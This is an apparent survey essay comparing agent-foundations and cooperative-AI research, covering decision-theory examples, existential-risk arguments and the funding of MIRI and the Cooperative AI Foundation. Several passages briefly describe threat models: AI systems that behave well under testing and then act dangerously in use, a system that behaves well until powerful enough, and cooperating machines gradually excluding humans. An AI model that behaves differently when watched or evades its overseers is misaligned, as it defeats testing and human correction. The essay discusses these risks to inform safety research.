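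It then covers the case where a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. In experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged in simulations where the better-scoring programs spread. Someone who wants two companies' agents to make a deal might therefore let them inspect each other's code, while someone who wants one AI system to monitor another might prevent it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but which outcome serves the people the agents act for is a question for cooperative AI, so the line between the fields can run through a single paper.

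### The case against a sharp line

Even if the two questions are distinct, one may be impossible to answer without the other. Clifton's paper, the 2020 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes the best case for this view. The Center works on worst-case risks from advanced AI. The agenda's aim is clearly that of cooperative AI, since it is to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation, such as wars and extortion, between very powerful AI systems or the people who use them.

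In one example, two countries both want a territory worth 100. The stronger country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side loses 50 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, fighting gives the stronger country 60 − 50 = 10 and the weaker one 40 − 50 = −10. If they trust the same war simulator, they could instead award the territory by a lottery with the same odds. The lottery is worth 60 to the stronger country and 40 to the weaker one, so each would be 50 better off than if they fought. The agenda covers what might stop powerful AI systems from reaching agreements like this, and how to remove the obstacles.

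However, its section "Foundations of rational agency" covers how limits on computing power should change decision theory, and how an agent should treat other agents' choices that are connected with its own but not caused by it. These are central questions of agent foundations, and Clifton includes them because the answers affect whether agents cooperate. In Hofstadter's game, for instance, EDT agents that know they are similar could earn $38 each, while CDT agents would earn $5 each.

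Commitment is another example. An agent can sometimes protect itself by adopting a binding policy, such as never giving in to threats. But it should hesitate to bind itself if it suspects its model of the situation is wrong. Working out how much it should hesitate requires a theory of choice for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. Clifton suggests starting with work on decisions under ambiguity, including that of Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose decision rule infra-Bayesianism also uses.

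The boldest part of the agenda extends the idea of cooperation between copies to the whole universe. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers civilisations too far away for us ever to contact. If some of their inhabitants reason as we do, then our taking their values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for ours. Clifton argues that because there could be vastly many such agents, getting an AI system's decision theory right may matter even more than giving it the right goals. The argument depends on a very large universe, on rejecting CDT, and on being able to learn something about what distant agents value. Clifton acknowledges that these ideas need much more work, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the topic says that it isn't currently a research priority.

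Clifton admits that formal theories of rationality may be of little use for understanding the AI systems that people actually build, especially if those systems are black boxes. Even where cooperative AI does need results from agent foundations, the two are arguably still separate fields, just as bridge engineers need to know how strong steel is but don't have to study metallurgy. However, engineers can look up the strength of steel, whereas nobody can look up the right decision theory, and the choice between two leading candidates completely changes the outcome of Hofstadter's game. Until agent foundations settles its questions, researchers in cooperative AI will sometimes have to work on them themselves.

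The Center's more recent work has the same character. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview*, it now concentrates on the personalities that language models acquire in training and on safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the lottery between the two countries, for example, both gain if they would otherwise have fought, and nothing needs to change if they would not have.

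Yet a rational agent might still refuse the lottery. Suppose the stronger country is determined to fight. Without the lottery, the weaker country would surrender, because surrendering gives it 0 and fighting gives it −10, and the stronger country would get the whole territory. With the lottery, pressing its claim is worth 40 to the weaker country, so it has no reason to surrender, and the stronger country's expected share falls from 100 to 60. The Center lists this incentive to make higher demands as one of three obstacles to safe Pareto improvements. Whether an agent should accept such an improvement anyway depends on what it ought to believe about how others will respond. A 2026 post from the Center argues that researchers should approach such problems by asking which beliefs are reasonable, instead of assuming that the agents will play an equilibrium.

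## Why people worried about existential risk pursue this theory

Most people who study self-trust or the grain of truth hope to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The link isn't obvious, because a theorem about ideal learners can't stop a dangerous machine by itself. The case for the research has five premises:

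1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of their errors will be irreversible.
3. To foresee these errors, people need concepts of goal, belief and choice that they don't yet have.
4. Researchers can find these concepts in time.
5. The concepts will apply to trained neural networks, which are what companies actually build.

If each of the argument's five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. With extinction at stake, that would still be a strong reason to do the research. Critics therefore mostly argue that the chance is much lower, or that other research would help more.

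The premises combine the views of several writers, and one of the clearest early statements comes from a critic, Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he reports that he and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down the case for MIRI's research before falling back on a simple version. That version says that advanced AI will change the world enormously, and that beyond some point nobody may be able to intervene. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and choose, people will make many mistakes in designing one, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. This case relies on the general value of understanding a machine well enough to avoid unforeseen problems, rather than on matching particular theorems to particular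 disasters.

### Will capable systems pursue goals?

One reason to expect AI systems to have goals is the coherence argument, although nobody has proved its first premise. A more practical reason is that people want them to finish long tasks, and a system that keeps choosing actions until a task is done behaves much as if it had a goal.

Developers could try to build AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts. Its world model would generate causal theories to explain observations, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues identify three properties of agents: intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goal-directedness. They want a system with the intelligence but without motives of its own. It would also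 distinguish between the truth of a statement and the fact that somebody made it, since people can lie or be mistaken.

Someone could still turn such a system into an agent. For example, if the delivery robot's computer only answers questions about which route has the highest expected utility, an engineer can connect its answers to the wheels. The proposal also needs some of the same theory, because its builders would have to know what distinguishes an agent from a system that only predicts. Both parts of the system would ideally be Bayesian, so they also face the problems of realizability and logical uncertainty. Although Scientist AI is a good reason to doubt that dangerous goals are inevitable, it is a weaker reason to give up the research.

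### Errors that nobody can undo

Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't if a failure leaves nobody able to correct the system. Dewey agrees that this could happen with some advanced systems. Testing may not prevent such a failure. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), good test results would be even weaker evidence of safety if future systems could behave well to pass and then act dangerously in use.

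Dewey objects that weaker systems will probably fail first. If a lack of understanding exposes people to many unforeseen problems, some should appear while the damage is still limited, and researchers looking for them can then develop the missing theory. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits his prediction fairly well. It was alarming but far from irreversible, and at least one paper has since treated the agents' behaviour as a puzzle for game theory.

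Nate Soares, replying to Dewey, compared the mistakes he worries about to a choice in the programming language C in the early 1970s. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The choice looked minor, but a program that misses the marker runs past the end of the text, and such errors are still a major source of security holes. Soares thinks a serious flaw in an AI design is less likely to cause a catastrophe than to produce a system that doesn't work, or one that its developers can easily see is misaligned but can't fix in a reasonable time. Early warnings are therefore less reassuring than they seem, because developers may understand a warning and still not know what to do.

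### The missing concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is a dialogue set in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but don't have Newtonian mechanics. The researchers are trying to find out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an idealised Earth forever, rather than where to point the rocket. If they can't solve the cannonball problem, they don't understand orbits, and their rocket will probably miss the Moon.

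John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) explains why rough concepts might not be enough. A rough measure often works until someone tries hard to exploit it. Suppose a device has a secret internal signal that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it leaks a radio signal that is 0 when the secret is 0, and 1 otherwise. The correlation between the two signals is zero, so a designer who checks only that will think the device is secure. But a listener who hears 0 knows the secret is 0. The right measure is Claude Shannon's mutual information, which is zero only if the leak reveals nothing. Here it is 0.92 bits, out of 1.58 bits in the secret. Wentworth wants definitions of goals and values that hold up equally well when a powerful AI system optimises for them.

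Supporters disagree about how exact the theory has to be. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguish four arguments for the research:

| Argument | What the research has to produce |
|---|---|
| incidental utility | some knowledge that helps with AI safety |
| deconfusion | clearer concepts, even without an exact theory |
| precise specification | a theory exact enough to build at least one safe system |
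| prediction | a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI system will act |

Incidental utility is the easiest of these arguments to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to any other. According to the other three, nobody can align a smarter-than-human system without such research.

Dewey doubts that claim. He would train AI systems to reason in steps that people approve of or would take themselves, an idea he draws largely from Paul Christiano. A disastrous decision could then come only from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system could also learn rules of thumb and sanity checks that nobody knows how to formalise, and it wouldn't have to copy human judgement perfectly. Christiano points out that even a system with a very vague understanding of people could guess that they don't want it to kill them. He compares acceptable behaviour to a massive crater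 around the ideal, because a system that starts anywhere within it will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulation, and so will eventually reach the ideal.

Recent experience partly supports Dewey. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But this improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes that greater capability brings.

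One commenter on Dewey's post suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticise, and that many of its problems would also arise for MIRI. For example, Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can be unreliable in ways similar to trained networks. If he is right, theory about ideal learners may be more relevant to trained systems than Dewey expected.

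Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a different criticism in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that Christiano's theoretical ideas soon lost their connection to the engineering done in their name, much of which used people's preferences between answers to train language models. Human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one more than 100 times as large that had learned only from examples. Ngo thinks this work contributed to ChatGPT and so sped up the whole industry, while Christiano thinks it mattered much less to ChatGPT's success. If Ngo is right, the work left less time to find the missing concepts.

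### Mathematics or science?

There may also be no exact concepts to find. In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or biological fitness. Momentum has a short, exact definition that engineers can calculate with. Fitness is also a useful idea, but what makes an organism fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings. At the time, Ngo was sceptical that a theory of rationality would resemble the theory of momentum.

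Alex Altair does expect an exact theory, and his essay *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the search for it as not quite mathematics or science. He wants to understand something in the real world, but he spends his time reading mathematics and trying to state and prove theorems. He can't think of an experiment that would help. The powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test, and he thinks current models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. A chemist needs data to discover the laws of matter, but Altair believes we already know the relevant laws for agents, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what follows from them.

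His model is the theory of computation. Researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computers before anyone had built one, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability didn't depend on experiments. One commenter objects that Turing was answering a purely mathematical question from David Hilbert, and that the paper's use in building computers came later. Altair isn't confident about the history. If the commenter is right, the example still shows that a useful theory can come from pure thought, but it is weaker evidence that people can produce one on purpose when they need it.

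In the longest reply to Altair, a commenter accuses him of a selection effect, because people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the many more that didn't. The commenter adds that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, so a theory of agency that doesn't describe either probably won't describe the first dangerous systems. Another commenter compares the field with string theory, which is also very hard to test. A third defends Altair by listing concepts that came largely from thought, such as Einstein's account of simultaneity and Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, and points out that most experiments lead nowhere too. Altair replies that he constantly checks whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims, which he doesn't yet have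 after more than three years of work.

The critics' point is stronger for descriptive theories than for normative ones. Experiments can't show whether a rational agent should take one box or two, but they can show whether trained agents contain world models. Richens and colleagues, for example, tested their theorem on an agent that violated the theorem's assumptions. Altair's own questions are largely descriptive, which makes his lack of interest in experiments harder to defend.

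In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo says he now holds a view very close to the realism he once criticised, and that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Time, and AI mathematicians

In 2014, MIRI argued that researchers could already make progress on foundational problems, but it later lost confidence that they would finish soon enough. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that people have done about 10–20% of the work needed for alignment as a whole, and doubts that they will finish in time. Meanwhile, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes AI capabilities as growing exponentially, and perhaps accelerating recently as AI starts to help develop AI.

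The same progress could speed up the theory. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. In agent foundations, GPT-6 Astra has already improved Kosoy and Pathak's bound on how fast an infra-Bayesian agent can learn.

That bound was an unusually suitable problem for AI because Kosoy and Pathak had already written down precisely what they wanted to prove. By contrast, nobody has satisfactorily defined what would happen if a program gave a different output, so a machine has no precise statement to prove. Altair says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Suppose a theory needs 20 years of work on definitions and 10 years of proofs. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the total only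 drops from 30 years to 21.

AI systems may also learn to propose good definitions. People would then have to judge the proposals, because no software can check whether a definition captures what people mean by "goal". Critch similarly thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave questions about how a society should make decisions to future AI systems, because people would become less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. AI mathematicians therefore make researchers more likely to find the concepts in time, but mainly by speeding up the work that was already easiest to specify. It is unclear whether this outweighs the faster growth in capabilities.

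### Will the theory fit trained systems?

Dewey doubted in 2017 that MIRI's theory would apply to the systems companies build. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design the system or fix its problems. AIXI and Solomonoff induction didn't seem to have been useful for real systems. One could in theory describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but he suspected that this wouldn't help anyone understand how the network worked or might fail. An approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

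He thought the research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned systems if it reached maturity and there was little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other alignment work. He still wanted some of the research to continue, partly because few other researchers or funders would support it.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thinks Shannon's work, Turing's work and Bayesian probability are better examples of useful theory. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian probability to justify their methods even when they can't apply it exactly. He wants a theory of logical uncertainty to help in the same way.

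There is now a little evidence on Dewey's example. A commenter on Altair's essay reports having predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, and says a later experiment supported this. The commenter calls the connection very loose. The result suggests that the ideal describes something about trained networks, but not that it can be used to predict how they will fail.

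Ngo's *What just happened?* offers a newer reason for hope, which is that a theory of agency might be used to align neural networks that others have built without one. Christiano had predicted that companies might build very general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, which he called "prosaic" AI, and Ngo thinks events have proved him right so far. But Christiano contrasted aligning prosaic AI with understanding intelligence, as if the understanding were useful mainly for building a different kind of machine. Using the theory to align existing networks is more realistic in 2026 than designing a rival system from scratch, but it is also more demanding, because the theory has to describe machines that nobody designed to fit it.

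### A million safe operations

Andrew Critch's argument doesn't depend on a single decisive error. In his 2020 assessment of research areas, he imagines some kind of AI-related operation that happens at least a million times, which is a modest number for a world of billions of people. If p is the average chance that one operation avoids a disaster such as human extinction, the chance that all of them do is

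P(all safe) = p^1,000,000

For this to be 55%, p has to be about 99.99994%.

| Each operation is safe with probability | All million are safe with probability |
|---|---|
| 99.999% | 0.005% |
| 99.9999% | 37% |
| 99.99994% | 55% |
| 99.99999% | 90% |

Testing can't easily provide such confidence. A thousand successful trials in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million operations. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is low enough for Critch's 55%, one would need about five million trials without a failure. The conditions would also have to stay the same, and Critch expects them to change. A theory that covers every case could make so many trials unnecessary.

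The average can mislead, though, because Critch takes it on a logarithmic scale. If all million operations use one design that is either always safe or dangerous from the start, a 55% chance that the design is safe gives the same average. All the risk is then in the first operation, because if it is safe, the rest will be too. The argument is therefore strongest for operations that fail for separate reasons. It also supports any research that gives general guarantees, but Critch favours agent foundations because he sees agents and their decisions as the building blocks of society.

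Even so, he gives the field only 3 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He gives it 8 for educational value, the highest of the ten areas he rates, because it does the most to question mistaken assumptions. He calls his scores entirely subjective. A commenter later offered another set, made up on the spot by intuition.

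| Area | Critch: helpfulness | Critch: educational value | Commenter: helpfulness | Commenter: educational value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| preference learning | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| interpretability | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Despite the 3, Critch thinks that work on the theory could be extremely helpful if it is aimed at real ethical problems. He also thinks that people could misuse the theory, for example to manipulate public opinion or to build a powerful decision-making system with the wrong goals. Of the five areas in the table, the two sets of scores differ most on preference learning, which teaches machines what people want, and computational social choice, which studies algorithms for group decisions. This difference reflects a larger question about what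 alignment can achieve.

### One system or a whole society?

Alignment research usually considers one AI system and one user. Critch argues that this isn't enough for existential safety and may do harm, because companies will release powerful systems sooner once they can make them do what customers want. Society then has less time to agree on treaties and other rules. He thinks technical researchers can help most by preparing for demands that governments will make later. Once researchers have published a way to make AI systems fair or accountable, a law that requires it looks reasonable, and companies can't dismiss it as easily.

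Christiano disagreed in the comments. Suppose a company scores its systems for reliability and speed, and releases one when the two scores add up to 10. Without safety research, a system might come out with 5 for each. Research that adds 2 points of reliability could lead the company to release the system earlier, with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed, so it would also be more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much to companies that one can treat it as the only factor. In that case, the company releases the system as soon as its reliability reaches 5, so the research makes the release earlier but doesn't make the released system more reliable.

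Christiano also defended alignment more directly, arguing that AI systems might competently pursue something nobody wants, and that developers are less likely to release such systems if they can control what their systems try to do. Aligned systems, he added, could help people negotiate agreements and oversee their institutions. He agreed that many problems would remain, but thought that solving them would mostly require better institutions and AI that is better at the relevant tasks, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to reform institutions.

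Critch answered that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier. Other people must also be able to see what the assistants are doing and that it is fair, or disputes about them could make society less stable. He said that problems other than misaligned individual systems made up the largest part of his estimate of existential risk. Neither of them had a way to measure the risks they were comparing, so the exchange didn't settle the question.

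Kosoy summarised the dispute by distinguishing atomic alignment (aligning one system with one user) from social alignment (aligning all AI systems, taken together, with society as a whole). If atomic alignment falls behind capabilities, AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing of value. If only social alignment falls behind, a small group may take absolute power, or rival groups may go to war. If both keep up, everyone can benefit. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus. She thought the right focus depended partly on how much more powerful AI becomes with greater investment. If one system ends up far ahead of all others, the outcome depends on who controls it. If there are many powerful systems, they also need to coordinate well with each other.

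### The fear of conflict

People who worry mainly about conflict between AI systems, such as those at the Center on Long-Term Risk, have a different reason to study the theory. The five-premise argument is mostly about a system with the wrong goal, but conflict can be disastrous even if every system serves its own user perfectly. The agents in the Traveler's Dilemma, for example, can ruin a service while each is aligned with its own group. The worry does depend on there being several systems powerful enough to do great harm to each other or to bystanders. Different parts of the theory also matter to people with this worry. They need to know how AI systems will respond to threats, promises and copies of themselves, whereas an engineer who fears a misaligned successor needs to know when to trust it.

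Critch shares this fear. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI in the coming decades and centuries comes from complicated interactions among many agents. Teaching separately trained systems to cooperate could prevent conflicts between fleets of machines that would greatly harm humanity as a side effect. But he worries that machines that cooperate better and faster than people could gradually exclude humans.

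The two motives can therefore lead to opposite advice. If each system serves its user well, better coordination between systems reduces the danger of war. But Kosoy points out that if atomic alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating.

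## Who does the work and who pays for it

Agent foundations is motivated by the fear of a misaligned system, and cooperative AI by the fear of conflict between aligned ones. The two fields share some mathematics but have different sources of money. Agent foundations developed at one nonprofit, MIRI, which let its agent foundations team go in 2024. Cooperative AI began with a paper by researchers at DeepMind and several universities, and about five months later it had its own foundation with a $15 million pledge.

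### MIRI's changes of direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main activity. The early work on tiling, reflective oracles and logical induction dates from the next few years.

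In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was not referring to agent foundations. MIRI kept supporting both the newer research and agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while its leaders looked for a better plan.

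MIRI's leaders settled on policy and communications. The public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, and the leaders had lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. MIRI now aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Research would continue at a lower priority. One senior staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

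The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money while MIRI handled the administration, but they decided to part ways. A critic of the decision argued that a halt to AI development is only useful if somebody uses the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for a halt should want this research to continue. A MIRI employee replied that he was glad the field existed and that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

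The critic's point is a good objection to the argument from time, because a long enough halt would give slow research a chance to finish. It doesn't apply to the employee's answer, since more time doesn't help if the approach itself is unpromising. MIRI's leaders knew the work better than almost any other funder could, so their loss of hope is real evidence against it. But the employee explained it only in general terms, without identifying any result that had failed or any assumption that had turned out to be false.

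Abram Demski described his departure from MIRI in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024). He had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about leaving, grant applications and a job search had taken up much of his research time that year. He had no grant yet and had set up a Patreon page, where members of the public could pay him a regular sum. He wrote that he would much rather get money directly from people who valued his work than keep justifying it in applications. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue the same research, and he planned to do so.

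Demski was also tired of secrecy. MIRI had kept some of its research private, and he found it hard to see how that work could affect the world. The idea had always been that a good enough discovery would lead to something, but he never knew what. He also thought secrecy had slowed the research considerably because outsiders couldn't respond to it, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He intended to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. *Understanding Trust*, his paper with two co-authors on when one agent can trust another, appeared the following year.

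### Agent foundations without a home

Some supporters thought the split might be healthy. One drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision but never published it, because after talking to the team he concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. They could then choose their own problems and approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics. He hoped for an umbrella organisation that would first host individual researchers and perhaps later become a more organised team.

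This happened only in part. Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little money, and the researchers mostly went back to applying for grants separately. Applying separately leaves each researcher free to choose what to work on, but each one spends time on applications, as Demski had, and a long project depends on a series of short grants.

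Alex Altair, who expects to find an exact theory of agents, works at Dovetail, a research group that aims to make powerful AI safer through mathematical research on the nature of agents. Iliad organises two series of conferences. The smaller is called Agent Foundations, and its third meeting, planned for about 35 people, was held over five days at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2026. The larger, also called ILIAD, covers mathematical work on alignment in general. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at its third meeting, in Berkeley in August 2026, and offered free tickets and help with travel costs for those who needed it. Participants propose and lead their own sessions. The subjects include agent foundations, singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how networks learn) and safety by debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge.

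The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which supports alignment research. *Learning Theory*, part of its agenda, includes a question that comes directly from Kosoy's programme. AISI would like a prior that favours simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, but that a computer can use. An agent with this prior should be able to work out its best plan and its expected regret in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The aim is for proofs about alignment to apply to agents that could run on the hardware of the largest current models, not only to idealised reasoners.

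A second question on the agenda concerns agents that run computations as part of their thinking. AISI would like a method for such an agent to learn how an unknown program behaves from a few queries, with a proven limit on its errors. This is close to the problem of logical uncertainty. But most of the agenda is about trained neural networks, including questions such as why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. The Alignment Project might therefore support some agent foundations research, mainly work on learning, but it is less likely to support work on Newcomb's problem.

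### A foundation for cooperative AI

A commentary in the journal *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) on 4 May 2021. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, provided the money. The people first named as prospective trustees included Allan Dafoe, the lead author of the 2020 paper; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Five of the paper's eight authors are now trustees or advisers of CAIF.

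The Swiss funder Macroscopic Ventures has had two earlier names. It started in 2019 and became Polaris Ventures in 2022, when it had about $200 million, according to the EA Forum, a website for people in the effective altruism movement. It gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and one of its main aims is to reduce existential risks from conflict. It has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk and invested in Anthropic.

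The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its first major grant, of $500,000, to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, which Vincent Conitzer leads. The lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with an emphasis on cooperation. The Swiss nonprofit that endowed CAIF gave the lab another $3 million directly, according to CAIF's *Announcements*. All $3.5 million therefore came originally from that nonprofit.

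By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants, worth a little over $3 million in total, and every one went to researchers at universities. These five give an idea of the range:

| University | Amount | What the researchers study |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | decision theory and game theory for AI agents |
| Stanford | $500,000 | how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
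| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | how well language models negotiate and cooperate with people |
| Harvard | $233,264 | how to combine the preferences of a group into one policy |
| Cornell | $123,682 | what it means for an agent, or a group, to intend something |

The Harvard project addresses, on a small scale, what Kosoy calls social alignment. It compares voting with choosing the policy that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities. Under the second method, a policy that gives two people utilities of 5 and 4 beats one that gives them 9 and 1, because its product is higher (20 rather than 9), even though its total is lower (9 rather than 10).

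Later grants also went to organizations other than universities. The Cooperative AI Foundation listed five more grants in July 2025, including £74,344 for the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how language models might acquire goals such as spite. Another went to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which is examining how interactions between AI agents could threaten international security.

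CAIF also supports doctoral students through a PhD fellowship. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applications in the first round (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*) and 14 from 240 in the second (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). The 2026 announcement reports 35% growth in applications, although an increase from 150 to 240 would be 60%. Fellows get money for conferences and computing, and the highest-ranked also get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years.

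Until recently, the Cooperative AI Foundation depended on one donor nearly as much as agent foundations had depended on MIRI. Its 2026 advertisement for its first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer*, listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. The foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, who had spent two years on strategy at AISI. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) gives her starting date as October 2026.

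New funders had already arrived by then. In June 2026 CAIF announced a joint call for research worth up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the charity Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Google's charitable arm also supports the call. The money would fund ten of the largest grants, at $1 million each, or 33 of the smaller ones, at $300,000 each. The partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), CAIF justifies the call by arguing that market forces will solve some of the problems of interacting agents but leave gaps. That is plausible, since a company has good commercial reasons to stop its own agents from getting in each other's way, but weaker reasons to prevent harm they cause together with a rival's agents.

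### How the two fields compare

No one seems to have published a count of the researchers in either field or a total for what funders spend on agent foundations, and the available figures measure different things.

| | Agent foundations | Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | grants to individuals, small sums through AFFINE, donations | $15 million commitment in 2021, joint call for up to $10 million in 2026 |
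| Main institutions | MIRI until 2024, now small groups and independent researchers | CAIF, university groups, Google DeepMind |
| Where work appears | online forums, technical reports, some journals and conferences | mostly academic conferences and journals |
| Academic posts | a few, such as Kosoy's at the Technion | many grant recipients are professors |
| Signs of size | about 35 places at the 2026 conference | 30 doctoral fellows in two rounds, 240 applicants in the second |

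CAIF's first two groups of fellows had almost enough people to fill the 2026 Agent Foundations conference. This suggests that cooperative AI is the larger field, but not by how much. A conference can be small because its organisers want long discussions, and a student may apply for a fellowship in cooperative AI after years of working on ordinary multi-agent learning. Contests attract even more people, but entrants don't necessarily work in the field. In 2023, CAIF funded a contest with a $10,000 prize pool at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and it drew 672 entries from 117 teams.

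Where people publish affects the feedback they get and their job prospects. Much of the work in agent foundations appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where authors can post a half-finished idea and get detailed objections within days, but university hiring committees usually give such posts little weight. Cooperative AI fits existing academic careers better, because game theory and multi-agent learning already had conferences, journals and professors. Future employers can see a student who works on cooperation between language models as an ordinary computer scientist. Some people in agent foundations are trying to move towards academic publishing. Demski mentioned academic papers as one way to make his work more open, and the organisers of the 2025 conference strongly encouraged people to submit papers.

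The two fields' budgets are a poor guide to their value, because much of the difference comes from one decision in 2021 by a donor who cares especially about conflict. Cooperative AI also produces experiments on current systems, which funders can assess more easily than a search for the right definition of a goal. And companies that sell AI agents have a direct interest in how those agents behave together. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the joint call as a step beyond a decade of work on individual models.

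Cooperative AI's funding has its own weakness, because the same people often hold several roles. Three of CAIF's seven advisers, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have also received its grants. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, is a CAIF trustee and works for Macroscopic Ventures, which funds both organisations. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when few people know a subject well, but they mean that several grants to the same kind of work may reflect one shared opinion about what matters instead of several independent ones.

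### People who belong to both

Two of the papers that Andrew Critch gave in 2020 as examples of good work in agent foundations were co-written by people who have since received CAIF money. Conitzer co-wrote the paper on disarmament games, and Joseph Halpern of Cornell co-wrote the one on partly transparent players. Halpern leads the project on intention in the table of grants. He has also worked on logical omniscience, the assumption that logical induction was designed to avoid. Neither researcher had to change subject to qualify as a researcher in cooperative AI. Cooperative AI had its own funding, and some of it supported theory that Critch had classed as agent foundations.

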